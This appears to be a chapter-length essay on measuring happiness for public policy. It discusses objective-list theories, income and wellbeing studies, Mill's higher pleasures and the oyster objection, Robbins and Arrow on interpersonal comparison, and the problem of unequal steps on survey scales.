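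How people rate their lives also depends on what they have just been thinking about. In Gallup surveys that the economist Angus Deaton analysed, Americans who had first answered questions about politics rated their lives about 0.6 points lower than those who had not. That difference is larger than the Treasury's estimate of how much unemployment lowers a person's satisfaction, apart from the effect of lost wages. Few respondents can have believed that their lives had become that much worse while they answered the questions.

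### Who writes the list?

Using an objective list, a government can say that the widows near Calcutta were badly off, whatever they told the interviewer. But it can also say that people are badly off only because they disagree with it.

Past examples of such lists give reason for caution. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and he did not expect them or women to live the life he described as best. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis listed life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reason and religion. He later added marriage, which he defined as the union of a man and a woman, and argued partly on that basis that the state should not treat gay relationships as equally valuable. Parfit's examples include having children, so a contented childless woman would be worse off in one respect than she thinks.

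Defenders of lists can reply that somebody also chose what counts as happiness in the other accounts. A hedonist's list has one item, pleasure, and he applies it even to people who would rather have knowledge or salvation. That is true, so hedonists cannot object to a list merely because somebody wrote it. But a short list gives officials fewer grounds for overruling people, which is why Bentham could use his against the sodomy law.

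Nussbaum's answer is that governments should guarantee opportunities, such as her ten capabilities, and leave people free not to use them. This protects the childless woman, but it does not help with children, because a school has to decide what they will actually learn before they are old enough to turn it down.

Parfit suggested combining the accounts. Perhaps knowledge is worth little to someone who hates acquiring it, and pleasure in something worthless is worth little too, but it is good to enjoy something that deserves enjoyment. Nozick similarly wrote that we want a life to which happiness is a fitting response. A government that accepted this combined account would not be satisfied with a school that taught its pupils a lot but made them miserable. The government would still need a list of what deserves enjoyment, though, and anyone who enjoyed things left off the list would still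 have grounds for complaint.

### When the measures disagree

Research on income suggests that the choice among the four accounts affects policy often enough that a government cannot leave it to philosophers. *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-being* (Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, 2010) used more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives from 0 to 10 and said whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment, sadness, worry and so on the day before. Life ratings kept rising with the logarithm of income, but feelings improved only up to about $75,000 a year. On these results, a tax on people who earned $150,000 would lower their life satisfaction but hardly affect how they felt from day to day.

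Matthew Killingsworth (2021) measured feelings differently, by contacting 33,391 employed American adults through their phones at random moments and asking how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. From about 1.7 million answers, he found that feelings kept improving as income rose well above $75,000, at the same rate as below it.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked with the psychologist Barbara Mellers to find out why their results disagreed. *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that feelings stopped improving with income only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people, at about $100,000. Among happier people feelings kept improving, and in the happiest group they improved faster at high incomes. They thought the earlier study had in effect measured unhappiness. Most people already answered yes to simple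 questions about whether they had enjoyed the previous day, which left no room for richer people to report enjoying it more.

The apparent conflict between mood and life satisfaction therefore came partly from the wording of the questions, but some of it remained. More income would probably not improve the daily mood of a rich person in the unhappiest group, and a hedonist government would do better to offer treatment for depression.

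A country's happiness ranking can depend heavily on how happiness is measured. The *World Happiness Report* for 2019 ranked Finland first of 156 countries for how people rated their lives, but 41st for positive feelings such as enjoyment and laughter on the previous day. Paraguay came first for positive feelings and 63rd for life ratings. A minister who wanted to copy the happiest country would first have to decide which measure to use.

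Adding items from an objective list changes the ranking of countries again. The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025, surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory about their health, relationships, character, sense of purpose and financial security as well as their happiness. Indonesia ranked highest and Japan lowest, although the *World Happiness Report* of the same year placed Japan above Indonesia. Participants rated themselves, so the study does not show who actually has better character or closer friendships. Indonesians and Japanese may also differ in how readily they praise themselves.

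People also do not always choose what they expect to make them happiest. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones (2012) put hypothetical choices to about 2,700 Americans. One was between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and a job that paid $140,000 but had awkward hours and left time for only six. Participants said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them the happier or more satisfying life. Across all the choices, the two answers agreed about 83 per cent of the time and otherwise differed systematically. More people chose the well-paid job than thought it would make them happier, and a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness helped to explain choices that expected happiness did not.

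A hedonist can call these choices mistakes. Someone who thinks welfare is the satisfaction of preferences can say that the participants wanted other things as well as happiness, and were willing to give up some happiness to get them. The experiment is consistent with both views, but it is evidence against the assumption that governments can use happiness surveys to find out what people would choose.

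Choices with real consequences show a similar gap. In a later study (2014), the same four economists surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training programmes. The rankings helped determine where the students would spend the next few years. The students also predicted how happy and how satisfied they would be at each of their top choices. Their rankings implied different trade-offs between features of the programmes, such as prestige, than their predictions of happiness did. Predicted life satisfaction came closer to the rankings but did not match them either. A health minister who assigned young doctors to the hospitals where they expected to be happiest would send some of them to hospitals they had ranked lower.

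## The objection that pleasure is a goal fit for pigs

Even if a government solved every problem of measuring pleasure and gave its people as much of it as they could have, some critics would not call the result a good society. Critics since ancient Greece have complained that a life of nothing but pleasure would suit an animal just as well.

### From Plato's oyster to Carlyle's pigs

In Plato's *Philebus* (1925 translation), Socrates asks the young Protarchus whether he would like to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would then need nothing else. Socrates then describes a life with pleasure and nothing else. Without intelligence, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. Without memory, he could not recall that he ever had, and without the power to calculate, he could not look forward to more. Socrates says this would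 be the life of an oyster, and Protarchus is speechless.

Socrates and Protarchus then consider a life of perfect knowledge without pleasure or pain, and agree that nobody would choose that either and that everyone would prefer a mixture. Plato is therefore arguing that pleasure is only part of what is good. A hedonist can reply that remembering and looking forward are pleasant, so the oyster's life, which has neither, lacks those pleasures. But Socrates offered Protarchus the greatest pleasures for his whole life. If Protarchus gets them and still lacks something, what he lacks must be something other than pleasure.

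By the end of the dialogue, Socrates ranks pleasure only fifth among goods. He says it would not come first "even if all the cattle and horses" claimed that it did, and he compares people who take their values from animals to augurs who trust in birds. Plato's contemporary Eudoxus had argued that pleasure must be the good because every creature pursues it. Mill's later proof resembles that argument in appealing to what people desire.

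Epicurus, who taught in Athens a few decades after Plato's death, made pleasure the goal of life. He meant mainly freedom from pain and anxiety, and he recommended plain food and the company of friends, but opponents still compared his followers to pigs. The Roman poet Horace turned the insult into a joke, inviting a friend to visit and laugh at him as a sleek, fat pig from Epicurus's herd.

In Victorian Britain, critics turned the insult on the utilitarians. In *Latter-Day Pamphlets* (1850), the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle wrote a mock creed he called "pig philosophy", in which pigs believe that the universe is an enormous trough and that their whole duty is to get more swill within reach. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, notes that commentators often take Carlyle to be the critic Mill was answering, though Mill wrote of German, French and English assailants.

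Behind the abuse there is an argument:

1. A society is better the more pleasure and the less pain its members have, and nothing else matters.
2. The amount of pleasure depends only on how intense it is and how long it lasts, whatever people are enjoying.
3. Contented, idle or drugged people could have more pleasure than people who study, work and bring up children.
4. A society of contented, idle or drugged people could therefore be the best one.

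The critics find the conclusion unbelievable and reject one of the first two steps. Imagine two towns of the same size. In one, people run businesses, quarrel about politics and put on plays, and each has 60 units of pleasure a year on balance. In the other, machines do the work while everybody takes a harmless drug and lies in the sun, and each person has 70 units. A government that counts only the amount of pleasure has to prefer the second town. Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, the sunbathers need not be deceived about anything.

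### Bentham on push-pin and poetry

Bentham accepted the second step. He wrote that, prejudice apart, "the game of push-pin is of equal value" with music and poetry. Push-pin was a children's game in which each player tried to push a pin across the other player's. Books often quote him as writing that, "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry", but the editor of the Classical Utilitarianism Web Site's online edition of Bentham's *The Rationale of Reward* points out that this wording is Mill's.

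Bentham thought push-pin might even be worth more than poetry. It scores well on what his calculation calls extent, because everyone can play it and only a few people relish poetry. It also scores well on purity, because it is harmless, whereas he regarded poets as deceivers whose work may do harm. Suppose an afternoon of push-pin gives each of 10,000 children 1 unit of pleasure, and a volume of poems gives each of 200 readers 20 units. The game produces 10,000 units and the poems 4,000, even though each reader gains far more than each child.

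Bentham was writing about how governments should use rewards, including rewards for the arts and sciences, so he had public money in mind. He scorned critics who set themselves up as judges of taste and thought they spoiled other people's innocent pleasures.

### Mill's answer

In *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*, a modern student anthology's title for part of *Utilitarianism*, Mill begins with a reply he credits to the Epicureans. Anyone who says that a life of pleasure is fit for pigs must think that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. If that were true, what is good enough for a pig would be good enough for us, and the comparison would be no insult. But people have abilities that pigs lack, and once aware of these abilities, they do not consider a life happy unless it involves using them.

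This answers the case of the trough but not that of the drugged town, where people may have found a stronger pleasure than thinking. Mill next argues that mental pleasures usually last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones, which he believes earlier utilitarians had fully proved. But this argument makes poetry's superiority depend on circumstances, and he wants to say that some pleasures are better in themselves. He writes that since we consider quality as well as quantity when we judge anything else, it would be absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone.

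Mill holds that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, even though they know it brings more discontent, then he considers it so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters.

Mill has no doubt how these judges decide. He thinks no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied. He attributes this mainly to a sense of dignity. He denies that people who refuse are giving up happiness, because happiness is different from contentment, and a creature that can enjoy little is easily contented. He writes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of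 the question.

Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, finds much the same argument in Plato's *Republic*, where the wise are the right people to ask because only they have tried every kind of pleasure. Aristotle, too, thought that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. Mill adds to Plato's argument the admission that the fool may be better satisfied. Gibbs explains that a dissatisfied Socrates need not be miserable, since he may be absorbed in a problem he has not yet solved. This describes many scientists and novelists well, but it doesn't help much with the sunbathers, who feel intense pleasure rather than merely having no complaints.

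People who know both kinds of pleasure often choose the lower. Mill says some do so out of weakness, just as people ruin their health while knowing that health matters more. Others, he says, can no longer enjoy the higher pleasures, because in most young people the capacity for them dies if their work and company don't exercise it. He also defends relying on people who know both pleasures to judge between them, arguing that there is no other way to compare even the amounts of two pleasures, just as we can only learn which of two pains is sharper by asking people who have felt both.

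### Haydn and the oyster

In *Mill on Utilitarianism*, Crisp (1997) returns to Plato's shellfish to show the problem with judging lives only by the amount of pleasure they contain. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at 77, and the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

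Crisp gives no figures, but suppose Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year, or 77,000 units over his 77 years. An oyster that gets 0.01 units a year reaches the same total after 77,000 ÷ 0.01 = 7.7 million years, and is ahead from then on. If its pleasure were ten times weaker, it would need 77 million years. Boredom would not stop the oyster from overtaking Haydn, because the oyster enjoys basking as much after millions of years as it did at first.

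Someone who counts only amounts must therefore choose the oyster's life if it is long enough. He may reply that nobody can imagine 7.7 million years, so our reluctance is poor evidence about their value. This reply has some force, because if the longer life contained 500 units a year instead of 0.01, its total would overtake Haydn's after only 154 years, and many people might then hesitate. But most people who refuse the oyster's life seem to do so because they think no amount of the same mild pleasure could match a life with music and friends, rather than because they misjudge a large number.

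Mill can agree with those who prefer a human life to an oyster's if some pleasures outrank any amount of others. We would then give each life a score for higher pleasures and a score for lower ones, and compare the second only when the first is tied. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. The oyster scores zero for higher pleasures, so however long it lives, its life ranks below any life that contains some.

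### Can a hedonist care about quality?

Sidgwick, Moore and the Oxford philosophers T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley all thought that Mill's appeal to higher pleasures put Haydn's life above the oyster's only by giving up hedonism. If a higher pleasure is better only because it is more pleasant, then its higher quality is just a greater quantity of pleasure, and enough oyster pleasure will still outweigh it. If it is better for some other reason, such as its nobility, then pleasure is not the only thing worth having for its own sake.

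Crisp replies that this begs the question. For Bentham, a pleasure's value depends only on its intensity and duration. Mill adds the kind of experience it is. Lasting four minutes is not good in itself, but it affects how much a pleasure is worth, and being intellectual could work in the same way. If critics ask why the kind of experience should matter, Mill can ask why intensity should, since every theory of welfare must leave something unexplained.

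The reply shows that Mill's position is consistent, but Crisp himself is not satisfied with it. If nobility can make an enjoyable experience more valuable, it is odd that it adds nothing to an experience that is not enjoyable. A gloomy naturalist might catalogue the plants of an unexplored region without much enjoying it. Crisp thinks the work makes the man's life better for him, but a hedonist cannot say so.

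Jonathan Riley, another defender of Mill, suggests that higher pleasures are infinitely more pleasant than lower ones. This claim is hard to interpret, and people who enjoy both philosophy and sex do not usually report that philosophy is infinitely more pleasant.

### Hauskeller's attack and Saunders's defence

Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, argues that Mill never explains what the quality of a pleasure is. Suppose someone asks what makes one car better than another and is told only that experienced drivers prefer it. That preference may help them choose a car, but the drivers presumably prefer it for some reason, such as its speed or safety, and the question was about that reason. Hauskeller says that Mill's word "quality" only stands in for such a reason.

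Hauskeller also doubts that the judges would decide as Mill expects. People who love Mozart sometimes go to the opera and sometimes stay at home and have sex, depending on how long it has been since they last did either. Mill can say that he is comparing whole ways of life. Hauskeller answers that he would refuse both a life of endless sexual pleasure without books and a life with every book ever written but no bodily pleasure. People like him want both kinds of pleasure, which does not show that either is superior.

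We also can't easily tell who the competent judges are. When somebody who has known poetry prefers beer and television, Mill says that the person is weak or has lost the ability to enjoy poetry. If preferring the lower pleasure is enough to show that someone is incompetent, the competent judges will always agree with Mill, so their agreement is no evidence for his view. Mill could avoid this circularity with an independent test, such as whether the person still understands poems and is moved by them, but some people who pass might still prefer beer and television.

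A hedonist can say that human lives are usually more pleasant than pigs' lives. Mill's critics believed that human lives are also nobler, and would be even if they were less pleasant. Hauskeller's main conclusion is that Mill shared this belief while also wanting to be a hedonist, and that the two are incompatible.

Saunders believes that much of this criticism misses what Mill was trying to do. Carlyle and others already thought poetry better than push-pin, so Mill only had to show that a utilitarian could agree. Saunders finds the missing reason in the sense of dignity that makes people feel some pleasures are beneath them. Quality can also be different from quantity. We may be able to measure what makes one car better than another, but the better car is not a greater amount of car.

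On Saunders's reading, Mill also allows us to trade the quality of pleasures against their quantity. Mill says that a pleasure is far superior in quality if judges would not give it up for any amount of another, but he does not say that every better pleasure passes this test. Saunders compares choosing between pleasures to judging philosophers by their publications. A committee may prefer many good papers to a few slightly better ones, but no number of papers at the level of an average undergraduate would outweigh one brilliant article. Likewise, it can be reasonable to stop reading poetry and eat chocolate cake once another hour of reading would bring little pleasure. Saunders also allows for more than two levels of quality. Sex may be better than some pleasures and worse than others, and sex within a loving relationship may be a different pleasure from a one-night stand.

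This theory is much more believable about choices such as how to spend an evening, but if quantity can make up for quality, a long enough oyster life is still better than Haydn's. If quality made each of Haydn's pleasures worth 1,000 times as much, his life would be worth 77 million units, and the oyster would overtake it after 7.7 billion years. Saunders can say that here, as with the undergraduate papers, the difference in quality is too great for any quantity to make up for. But we can line up pleasures from the oyster's to Haydn's so that each is only slightly better than the one before. If enough of each pleasure could always make up for the next, enough of the oyster's could make up for Haydn's. To avoid this conclusion, there must be two neighbouring pleasures that hardly differ, even though no amount of the lower one is worth a little of the higher. Crisp raises this puzzle in a footnote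 but does not solve it.

### When no amount of lower pleasure is enough

If Mill ranks pleasures lexically, Haydn's life is better than the oyster's however long the oyster lives, but Crisp says the best life is then austere. You would read philosophy for as long as you could properly enjoy it, and have a gin and tonic only when you were too tired to go on. He imagines choosing between reading all of Jane Austen and reading all of her except *Northanger Abbey* while also getting a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. The lexical ranking favours the first, though choosing the second seems perfectly reasonable.

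The problem is worse when we compare populations. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, describes the "Extreme Conclusion" that one person whose quality of life is marginally superior could matter more than any number of people with good lives. A government that believed this might neglect millions of contented people for the sake of one slightly more refined person.

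Beaumont suggests a reading of Mill with fewer of these problems. Mill wrote that the judges would refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure "which their nature is capable of", and no human being is capable of more than a lifetime's worth. Mill's main examples also compare whole ways of living, such as a human being's and a pig's. If his ranking applies to ways of living, a person who puts down a book to eat dessert has not chosen a pig's pleasure, because they still eat the dessert with a human mind. This reading fits ordinary life well, but its claim about quantity covers only what human beings can enjoy in one lifetime, so we cannot use it to answer an angel who offers millions of years.

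Nor does it tell a ministry of culture what to fund, because few budgets offer a choice between human life and pig life.

### Who chooses for the public?

Suppose a city can afford one of three projects. For simplicity, its officials sort the pleasures they expect from the projects into higher and lower, although Saunders would object to this.

| Project | Higher pleasure | Lower pleasure | Amount only | Higher pleasure counted five times |
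|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Street festival | 1,900 | 2,500 | 4,400 | 12,000 |
| Swimming pool | 200 | 6,000 | 6,200 | 7,000 |

A follower of Bentham would build the pool. If higher pleasures count twice as much as lower ones, the pool still wins by 6,400 to 6,300. If they count five times as much, the city should hold the festival. The orchestra beats the festival if they count more than 15 times as much, and the city should pay for the orchestra if they outrank any amount of lower pleasure. The officials therefore cannot choose until somebody has decided which pleasures are higher and how much better they are.

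Mill would ask competent judges which of two pleasures is better. Crisp thinks a judge must have enjoyed both, and for the right reasons, which rules out someone who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds him of a beautiful lecturer. The philosopher Alan Ryan, whom Crisp quotes, doubts that many people qualify, since a philosopher may be as half-hearted about debauchery as a sensualist is about Hume. Crisp replies that he knows plenty of philosophers who appreciate physical pleasures too. Even so, if 80 people in a survey of 1,000 truly enjoyed both opera and football, and 50 of those preferred opera, those 50 would decide the question for the other 950.

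Broadcasters have had to decide what is worth enjoying. John Reith, who ran the BBC in its early years, wrote in 1924 that few people knew what they wanted and very few what they needed. The BBC had a monopoly, so listeners who disagreed could not turn to another British station. A state that taxes football fans to pay for opera also relies on somebody's view of what is worth enjoying, unless it can show that the opera benefits them in some other way.

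Crisp asks whether Mill's theory would require far higher taxes for education and the arts, perhaps at the expense of sport. He answers that Mill remained a democrat and expected democracy to bring more people to the higher pleasures in the long run. That is true, but Mill's respect for competent judges extended to politics. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed extra votes for people with more education or more demanding occupations.

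Mill's theory of higher pleasures gives officials less power over people's leisure than it might seem to. A higher pleasure must still be a pleasure, so someone bored by an opera gains nothing from it, and forcing him to attend would probably put him off for good. If Mill is right that the capacity for such pleasures is lost without use, a city would do better to pay for music lessons and shorter working hours than for cheap seats that only existing opera lovers will use.

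### Is the objection only snobbery?

A hedonist can answer the critics without ranking pleasures. The pleasures people call low are usually somebody else's, and the list changes with fashion. Moralists once warned young women against novels, which schools now assign, and Austen defended novels against such critics in *Northanger Abbey*. If one person enjoys a novel and another enjoys something else just as much, and neither harms anybody, the hedonist sees no reason for a government to think more highly of the reader.

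He can add that a government which counts all the effects will pay for schools and art anyway. Suppose an hour of push-pin gives a child 15 units of pleasure and a music lesson gives her only 10. If the lesson also adds 1 unit a year for the next 40 years, its total is 50 units. Poetry has similar advantages, since readers seldom tire of it and need no partner to enjoy it. Education also produces nurses and engineers, whose work makes other people happier. Mill likewise thought that people's nobility certainly benefits everyone around them, even if it is doubtful that it makes *them* happier.

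Taking all the effects into account also makes the drugged town less attractive. Somebody has to make the drug, repair the machines and notice when an epidemic begins, and people who spend all day lying in the sun are unlikely to do these jobs well. In the real world, then, a hedonist has good reasons to oppose most of what his critics fear.

But these reasons depend on the facts. If push-pin brings more pleasure in the long run, the hedonist has to prefer it, and he may be proud of that. People can also reject the drugged town without being snobs. A retired miner who takes up Greek may believe that his own life would be worse if he spent it sedated, without looking down on anyone. If the machines never failed and the drug had no side effects, a government that counted only pleasure would have to advise him to give up Greek and take the drug.

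## Whether one person's happiness can be compared with another's

The retired miner can try a year of Greek and a year on the drug, then decide which he enjoyed more. A government has to choose for a whole town. If a policy would make the miner less happy and his neighbour happier, officials who want the greatest total happiness must decide whether her gain is larger than his loss. Nobody has lived both lives, so nobody can compare them from experience as the miner can compare his two years.

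Suppose Anna and Ben each rate how well they would live under two policies, P and Q, each on their own scale. If we have no way to convert between the two scales, we could double all of Anna's numbers, or subtract 3 from each, and describe her life just as accurately, much as we can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

| | P: Anna, Ben | Q: Anna, Ben | Higher total | Better for the worse off |
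|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scales | 8, 3 | 5, 7 | Q (12 to 11) | Q (5 to 3) |
| Anna's numbers doubled | 16, 3 | 10, 7 | P (19 to 17) | Q (7 to 3) |
| 3 taken off Anna's numbers | 5, 3 | 2, 7 | Q (9 to 8) | P (3 to 2) |

The ranking by total makes sense only if a one-point gain is the same increase in happiness for Anna as for Ben. Where her scale starts doesn't affect the ranking, because taking 3 off all her numbers lowers both totals equally. But a government that prioritises the worst-off has to know whose life is worse, and taking 3 off Anna's numbers could change the answer.

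### Robbins's challenge

In the early twentieth century, economists often argued that moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, attacked this argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He accepted that one person gets less and less from each further pound, since people buy what they want most first. But if a rich man prefers opera to a second dinner, and a poor woman prefers coal to new shoes, we still don't know whether the opera pleases him more than the coal pleases her. A blood test would not measure their satisfaction, and introspection would not let them compare it, because each can look into only one mind. Robbins concluded that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to exceed another's, so economists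 who made such comparisons were adding a value judgement.

In a 1938 article, Robbins recalled a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's principles to a Brahmin, a man of the highest caste. The Brahmin replied that they could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin and thought governments should treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he saw this as a moral assumption that he could not prove to somebody who rejected it.

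The usual reply is that we compare people's feelings every day, and on good evidence. A nurse who sees one patient with a kidney stone and another with a splinter knows which is in more pain. She relies on what they tell her, how they behave and what she knows about bodies. She may be wrong, for instance about a patient who never complains, but she can discover the mistake and change her mind. It is hard to see how such a discovery could correct her comparison if it were only a value judgement.

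Robbins knew that people make these comparisons, but he thought they were conventions because people have made them differently in different times and places. However, people have also disagreed about what causes fevers, and that does not make the causes conventional. His standard of proof is also too strict. No observation directly shows that another person feels anything, yet Robbins did not doubt that the poor have satisfactions. If a burnt child's screams and her nervous system are good evidence that she is in pain, they are also good evidence that she is in more pain than a child with a scratch.

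By this standard the Brahmin's claim looks weak, because an untouchable pulls his hand from the fire and grieves for his children just as a Brahmin does. The Brahmin could answer that untouchables feel everything a tenth as strongly, and behave the same because all their feelings are weaker in the same proportion. No behaviour could refute that, but we have no reason to believe it either. John Harsanyi thought we should assume that people with the same bodies and histories would feel the same, and look for a cause whenever we suppose they differ. Nobody has found a difference between the castes that would explain a tenfold gap in feeling.

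Evidence like the nurse's is good enough to compare the pain of a kidney stone with that of a splinter, but a ministry could not use it to work out whether opera gives Anna 1.2 times as much pleasure as coal gives Ben. Robbins seems to have been wrong that all such comparisons are value judgements, but right that economists had no measurements precise enough to add together.

If welfare is getting what one wants, comparison is harder still. Suppose Anna thinks a flat by the sea is as good as an even chance of a farm or a bedsit. We can then place the flat halfway between the other two on her scale, but we can't tell from this how large a range of welfare her whole scale covers compared with Ben's. Plant (2024) points out in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* that somebody could consider preferences incomparable for this sort of reason and still believe that people's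 feelings are quantities we can compare.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's way out

Many economists accepted Robbins's argument and tried to judge policies using only each citizen's order of preference. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this approach runs into serious trouble. He looked for a social welfare function that could rank three or more options from people's own rankings alone, without any information about how strongly they prefer one option to another, or about who is better off than whom. In the version of the theorem that economists now use, the function has to meet these conditions:

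- It works whatever rankings people have.
- Society's ranking is consistent, so if society ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
- If everybody prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Society's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society follows whatever everyone else wants.

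Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of them when there are more than two options. Majority voting meets them with two options, but with three it can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a city with three equally large groups is choosing between a swimming pool, a street festival and an orchestra. Group 1 ranks them in that order. Group 2 prefers the festival, then the orchestra, then the pool, and group 3 prefers the orchestra, then the pool, then the festival. Groups 1 and 3 then form a majority that prefers the pool to the festival, groups 1 and 2 form one that prefers the festival to the orchestra, and groups 2 and 3 form one that prefers the orchestra to the pool.

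The city could instead give each option 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. This always produces a consistent ranking, but the order of two options can depend on where councillors rank a third. Suppose three councillors rank pool, festival, orchestra, and two rank festival, orchestra, pool. The festival beats the pool by 7 points to 6. If the two councillors then move the orchestra to last place, the pool beats the festival by 8 to 7, although no councillor has changed which of the two they prefer.

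Now suppose we also know how satisfied the city's three groups would be, on a scale that means the same for all of them:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 8 | 1 | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Festival | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Orchestra | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 | 5 |

Each group ranks the options as before, but the majorities no longer prevent the city from choosing. The festival has the highest total and is best for whichever group is worst off. The rankings did not show that the pool would be dreadful for group 2 and that group 1 would hardly mind losing it.

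In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen worked out how much extra information the city needs. Arrow's result still holds if we know only the size of each person's gains on that person's own scale. If we can compare gains and losses between people, adding them up meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated to allow for the extra information. If we can compare only who is better off than whom, the rule that favours the worst-off meets them instead. Sen's solution depends on comparisons between people but does not settle which of these rules to use.

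Sen also showed that the comparisons need not be exact. His example is the emperor Nero playing his fiddle while Rome burns. Suppose the fire takes 10 units of welfare from each of 1,000 Romans and gives Nero 50. If we refuse all comparison between people, we cannot say that total welfare fell. But a rough comparison is enough, because Nero's gain could make up for the losses only if one of his units were worth at least 200 of anybody else's. We can ask of any policy how far wrong our comparison would have to be to change the answer.

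### Three assumptions behind a survey

Life-satisfaction surveys seem to supply the numbers that Robbins thought nobody could have. But to treat the answers as amounts of satisfaction that we can add and compare, we have to make three assumptions:

- Equal steps: a rise from 2 to 3 is as large as a rise from 7 to 8.
- The same use by different people: Anna's 7 and Ben's 7 describe equally satisfying lives.
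- The same use over time: a 7 in 1960 described a life as satisfying as a 7 does now.

Plant compares each person's scale to a measuring stick, which may be bent or may differ in length from other people's. He thinks we should ask how inaccurate the sticks are, since a slightly bent one is still useful. Some errors also cancel out, so the averages of two large groups are still comparable if both contain the same mixture of generous and harsh raters. But if Finns in general are generous raters, interviewing more Finns will not remove the error.

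Some studies, such as randomised trials, rely less on these assumptions. When researchers randomly assign 2,000 depressed patients to therapy or a waiting list, both groups will contain about the same number of people who give generous ratings. So the comparison is fair even if patients use the scale differently, provided that the therapy itself doesn't change how they use it.

### How unequal steps can reverse a result

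Suppose the two members of group A both rate their lives 5, while the two members of group B answer 2 and 7. Group A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Now suppose the steps on the scale are unequal, so that an answer of 7 represents 10 units of satisfaction, while answers of 2 and 5 represent 2 and 5 units. Group B then has the higher average, 6 against 5, even though the individuals are still in the same order and everyone uses the scale in the same way.

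Group A is ahead only if the distance from 2 to 5 is greater than the distance from 5 to 7. If the steps between 5 and 7 are on average more than one and a half times as large as those between 2 and 5, group B is ahead. But if group B had answered 2 and 5, no stretching of the scale could put it ahead, because we could pair each of its members with a member of group A who had answered at least as high.

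*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) examines surveys with a few ordered answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Its core argument is that ranking two groups' happiness without assuming anything about the size of the steps between answers would require, among other things, that nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gives the highest. Real surveys hardly ever meet these conditions.

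Researchers often get round this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Suppose group A has an average of 1 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people are spread around the average) of 1, while group B has an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Group A is ahead. Now suppose each step up the scale is larger than the last, so that a person with a score of *h* really has *e* to the power *h* units of happiness. The averages become:

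Group A: *e* to the power (1 + 1²/2) = *e* to the power 1.5 = 4.48

Group B: *e* to the power (0.9 + 1.2²/2) = *e* to the power 1.62 = 5.05

Group B now has the higher average, because its greater spread puts more people at the top, where the steps are largest. Whenever two bell curves differ in both average and spread, some scale of this kind, or its mirror image with the largest steps at the bottom, will reverse the order of their averages.

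Bond and Lang (2018), in a working paper also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, apply this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage and disability, the ranking of countries and the Easterlin paradox, and can reverse all of them. In American data, for example, average reported happiness is slightly lower in years when the country is richer, but people's answers are also less spread out. If the steps at the bottom of the scale are large enough, the reduction in misery outweighs the lower average, and happiness rises with income.

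### How unequal are the steps?

Bond and Lang show how people could be using the scale, but somebody who answers the question presumably wants to be understood. Plant argues that such a person would try to use the scale as other people do, and that equal steps are the obvious choice. Nobody could guess that a stranger meant each point as a tenfold increase, as on the Richter scale for earthquakes, because there are endless other scales of that kind.

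For *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States in April 2026. Participants rated their lives from 0 to 10, then placed the points of the scale along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The points began in random positions, so nobody could produce equal gaps by leaving them alone. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored the responses from 0, when all the steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole scale. People averaged between 0.15 and 0.20. Of those who passed checks on their attention and understanding, about 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5.

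People may not know how they used the scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur also had people rate their height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their height in centimetres. This gave a score of about 0.14. People may rate their lives differently from how they rate their height, but it is reassuring that the two methods roughly agree.

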